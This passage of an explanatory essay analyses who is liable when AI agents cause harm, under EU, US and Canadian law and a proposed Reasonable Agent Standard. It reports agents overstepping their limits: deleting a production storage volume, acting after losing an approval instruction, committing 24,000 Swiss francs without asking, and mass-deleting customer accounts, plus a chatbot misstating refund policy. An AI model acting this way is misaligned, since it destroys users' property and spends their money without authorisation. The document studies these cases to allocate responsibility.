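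The vendor's marketing would then help determine who had the provider's duties. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A vendor that banned credit decisions in its terms but advertised an agent reviewing loan applications would probably still have the provider's duties.

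If the vendor had excluded credit decisions everywhere and the billing company used the agent for them anyway, the company could become the provider by changing the system's purpose. It would then have to state the accuracy of a model it can't inspect. Small companies could easily take on this duty by accident, just by giving a general-purpose agent a new task.

Splitting the credit decision among several agents probably wouldn't avoid the rules, because the draft guidelines assess agentic systems as a whole, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Adding a human approver wouldn't avoid them either, since the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

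Two lighter duties already apply to ordinary agents. Since 2 August 2026, people have had a right to know when they are interacting with an AI system, which would apply if the billing agent answered complaints. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the EU softened this year.

### The postponed dates

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for systems connected with regulated products. The technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were not ready on time. Until the new dates, Article 26 of the Act doesn't oblige any deployer to follow a vendor's instructions.

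A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after it, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A provider that lawfully sold even one unit before that date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements.

A hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside the EU's AI Act "indefinitely", according to Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act (Soares, 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that this gives companies a reason to release their riskiest systems early.

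This exemption suits a product that stays the same for years, but vendors often replace the model inside an agent every few months. If a new model counts as a significant change, most agents will lose the exemption quickly. If it doesn't, a vendor could keep selling an agent under an exemption that the agent qualified for when it ran on a much weaker model.

Regulators enforce the Act mainly through fines. It gives injured people no right to compensation, so a client who suffers a loss has to rely on other laws.

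### The EU's new rules on defective products

The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

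A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use, among other things. A warning can affect what users should expect, but it can't by itself make an unsafe product safe. A vendor therefore can't avoid liability by listing everything that an agent might destroy. Some misuse is foreseeable. Anthropic, for example, knows how often Claude Code users turn off almost all checks, so it would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen this.

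The directive protects only natural persons, so the billing company couldn't claim for its lost database. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. Suppose an agent deletes two folders belonging to a freelance photographer, one of family pictures and one of a client's wedding. She could claim the cost of recovering the family pictures, but not the wedding pictures.

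It also excludes purely financial losses and breaches of privacy if nothing else was damaged. Most billing mistakes cause only these kinds of harm. If the agent overcharges a client by €200, she would have to claim under her contract with the company. If a stranger has read her invoices, she would have to use data protection law.

Where the directive applies, it protects the photographer much more than the vendors' terms do. No contract can limit the claim, so a $100 cap would not apply to her. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the vendor refuses. If an agent fails because of a defect in another company's model, she may also be able to claim against that company. But a court can reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault, for example by ignoring clear advice to keep a backup.

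### Negligence, warnings and design in the United States

To win a negligence claim in the United States, a person generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused harm by doing so. One well-known test of carelessness comes from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in a case about a runaway barge. Under this test, a person who fails to take a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L.

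In the earlier hypothetical example, removing the billing agent's power to delete and merge cut the expected loss by $38,000 a month. If an engineer could issue the narrower credential in an afternoon, a company that didn't do so would look careless. Approving 1,000 small corrections by hand cost about as much as the mistakes it might prevent, so skipping that step could well be reasonable. Courts treat the formula as a guide and rarely have such precise figures.

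A vendor's advice can count as evidence in this assessment even if it isn't binding. If the documentation told customers to withhold deletion permissions from the agent, the customer can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. The same documentation could also count against the vendor by showing that it knew about the danger and sold the product with deletion enabled.

Vendors can also be liable for failing to warn. A warning has to be clear and prominent enough for the people who need it, and a sentence deep in a 300-page system card may not meet that standard. If one of Anthropic's later models destroyed a customer's database, the customer could point out that the warning about irreversible harm was missing from the card's summary.

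A vendor may meet its duty to warn by warning the company that deploys an agent, even if that company's clients never see the warning. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, compares this to prescription drugs, where a manufacturer can satisfy its duty by adequately warning the doctor instead of the patient. The comparison works better when the customer is an engineer who can judge the danger than when it is a shop owner who has just subscribed to an agent.

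Even a good warning doesn't excuse a design that could reasonably have been safer. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic ignored a prominent warning label and put a tyre on a rim of the wrong size. The tyre exploded and injured him. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because a safer design was available. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of US law, also holds that a manufacturer should remove a danger from a product when it reasonably can, rather than leave it there and warn about it.

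For agents, the safer design might be a delay before deletion or a credential that can't delete. When PocketOS's agent used a route without a delay, Railway was already delaying deletions made through its website, so it would have been hard to argue that a delay was impractical.

Two obstacles make such claims difficult. Courts haven't settled when software counts as a product, although a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed in 2025. Many states also restrict claims for purely financial losses and leave businesses to rely on their contracts. In those states, the cap would still limit what the billing company could recover.

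### California's AB 316 and shared fault

California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It therefore covers both the vendor and the billing company. Neither is automatically liable under the law, because both can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault.

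Fault is hard to divide because several choices may each have been necessary for the harm. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose measuring a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability without that party's relevant decisions. A party's share of the fault would be proportional to this difference, but only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

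In an earlier example, the billing company had about a 21% chance of losing its database within a year. Using a credential that couldn't delete the database would have reduced this to zero, so the company's contribution is 21 percentage points. If a better default from the vendor would have stopped nine in ten such deletions, the risk would have fallen to about 2%, so the vendor's contribution is about 19 points. If nobody else was responsible, dividing responsibility in proportion to these contributions would assign about 53% to the company and 47% to the vendor.

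If the vendor had hidden that the credential could delete anything, the company might not have been able to foresee the loss, and its share of responsibility would then fall to zero. Hu and colleagues argue that users can foresee a harm only if someone has already given them meaningful information about the risk. Clear advice therefore shifts some responsibility to the customer, so vendors themselves benefit from writing it well. No court uses this formula, and the counterfactual probabilities would be hard to estimate after a single incident.

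### What a company owes the public

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and a page the chatbot linked to explained the policy correctly. Air Canada refused the refund.

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that the airline was liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. The tribunal rejected what it took to be Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt, the customer, had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and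 fees.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave bad information. But it would be odd if a company were liable for a false statement about a refund and not for an agent that took the money. The case also shows why good documentation may not protect a company against claims from the public. If the billing agent promises a client a refund, a correct policy elsewhere on the company's website is a weak defence.

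In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using Promise Theory, which studies how independent actors cooperate. His "Downstream Principle" places responsibility on whoever accepts a service, because they could have refused it. The billing company chose to use the agent and act on its output, so the company is ultimately responsible for that output.

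This is a good argument for holding the company responsible to its clients, who chose neither the agent nor its settings, but it is less convincing as a reason to excuse the vendor. A company can refuse a service only on the basis of what it knows, and the vendor usually knows more about how the model fails. Burgess accepts that negligence by either side could change how responsibility is divided between them.

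### The proposed Reasonable Agent Standard

Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard", under which courts would ask whether a developer built specific safeguards into an agent. The agent would have to describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. It would also have to show how certain it is and what sources it used, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter.

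The standard is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared plans, in which each person's plan has to allow for the other's part. In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman's plan included getting to Davos but not paying that much, so the agent should have asked him first.

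Yao would have a court use the agent's logs to examine the particular step that caused the harm:

- whether a person had set an overall goal;
- whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful action;
- whether the action was within the agent's permissions;
- whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation.

Yao compares an agent that chooses a bad way to pursue the user's goal, as in Davos, to an independent contractor, whose methods the client doesn't control. Responsibility would then tend to fall on the developer or deployer that left the agent unconstrained. Yao compares an agent that substitutes its own goal to an employee who has abandoned the job, and would hold the developer strictly liable for the design. When a user controls every step, ordinary product law applies.

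The contractor comparison fits the billing company poorly because the company is both the agent's user and its deployer. If it escaped liability as a user, a client would have to pursue a vendor she had never dealt with. Under *Moffatt*, she has the simpler option of claiming against the company she paid, which can then try to recover its losses from the vendor.

The confirmation rule would have helped in some of the failures described earlier. A confirmation request that named the production database would very likely have alerted someone before the agent deleted PocketOS's storage volume. Yue told OpenClaw to wait for her approval, but it lost that instruction. Yao requires the design to enforce confirmation, so the safeguard should remain even if the agent loses an instruction. The rule would have helped less at Amazon, where the engineers reportedly chose to let Kiro work without intervention.

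Yao sensibly argues that a user who knowingly selects an autonomous mode takes on more of the blame if the choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. But a general setting doesn't authorise every serious action. Turning on automatic replies, for example, isn't permission to publish false accusations about someone.

The rule is harder to apply to routine work. Yao counts an action as high-risk if it is irreversible, financially material, legally consequential or affects a third party. Almost every invoice correction affects a third party, so a literal reading would bring back thousands of confirmation prompts. Yao acknowledges the risk of approval fatigue. A better rule would require confirmation for irreversible actions and large sums, and use spending caps, which Yao also recommends, for the rest.

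Yao argues that judges can check for these features without expertise in machine learning. That is an advantage, but a feature can be present and still not work. The testers in Anthropic's experiment saw a prompt for every dangerous command and still approved most of them. A court should therefore also ask how often people reject bad requests, which vendors can measure.

The standard remains a proposal. Yao's four cases include a sanction against lawyers who cited invented judgments and a dispute over a companion chatbot, but no ruling on damage done by an autonomous agent. No court appears to have decided such a case in 2026 either.

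### The billing agent, with the advice ignored and followed

Suppose the billing company sells online photo storage to clients in California and Ireland. Its vendor advises customers not to let an unattended agent delete anything, to have a person approve merges, and to keep a backup that the agent can't reach.

In the first version, the company ignores all of this. One night the agent mistakes 500 accounts for duplicates and deletes them, along with their photos. One account belonged to a woman who shares an address and an initial with her daughter. The agent adds the mother's subscription to the daughter's bill, which raises it by $240. The company spends $80,000 rebuilding its records.

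In the second version, the company follows the advice. The agent proposes the same 500 merges during the day. An employee rejects 490 but approves ten, including the merge of the mother's and daughter's accounts, because the prompt shows their names and address but not their dates of birth. The agent can't delete the old accounts, so the company restores everything from them and its backup for $1,000. The daughter has still paid the $240 and seen her mother's invoices.

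| Claim | Advice ignored | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter against the company, for the $240 | Refund owed | Refund owed |
| Clients against the company, for the photos | Strong negligence claim | Little or no loss |
| Mother against the company, for the loss of privacy | Possible, especially in Ireland | Still possible, though the company's care may help it |
| Irish clients against the vendor, for personal photos | Possible under the new directive, if the agent was defective | Little or no loss |
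| Company against the vendor | At most 12 months' fees, or $6,000, and perhaps nothing | A better argument about a much smaller loss |

The company owes the refund in both versions, however carefully it supervised the agent, because the daughter never agreed to pay for her mother's subscription. In California, it couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defense. In Ireland, EU data protection law allows people to claim compensation for privacy breaches. The company could avoid liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible, which would be difficult because its own employee approved the merge.

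Following the advice helps the company mainly by reducing its loss from $80,000 to $1,000. It does little to improve the company's position against the vendor. The company could argue that the prompt should have shown the dates of birth, since Yao's transparency rule targets that sort of omission. But the contract still limits what the company can recover and makes it responsible for checking the agent's work.

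The vendor's position depends more on where the clients live. In California, the vendor could argue that the company ignored its clear warning. The clients could reply that a safer design would have blocked mass deletion by default. If the product did block it by default and the company knowingly turned the block off, the vendor would have a much better defence.

In Ireland, the company's carelessness wouldn't reduce what the vendor owed the clients for a defective product. The new directive doesn't let a manufacturer reduce an injured person's compensation because someone else contributed to the damage. Once the clients had been paid, the vendor could ask the company to reimburse part of the money, and only then would the two argue about whether either had ignored the other's advice.
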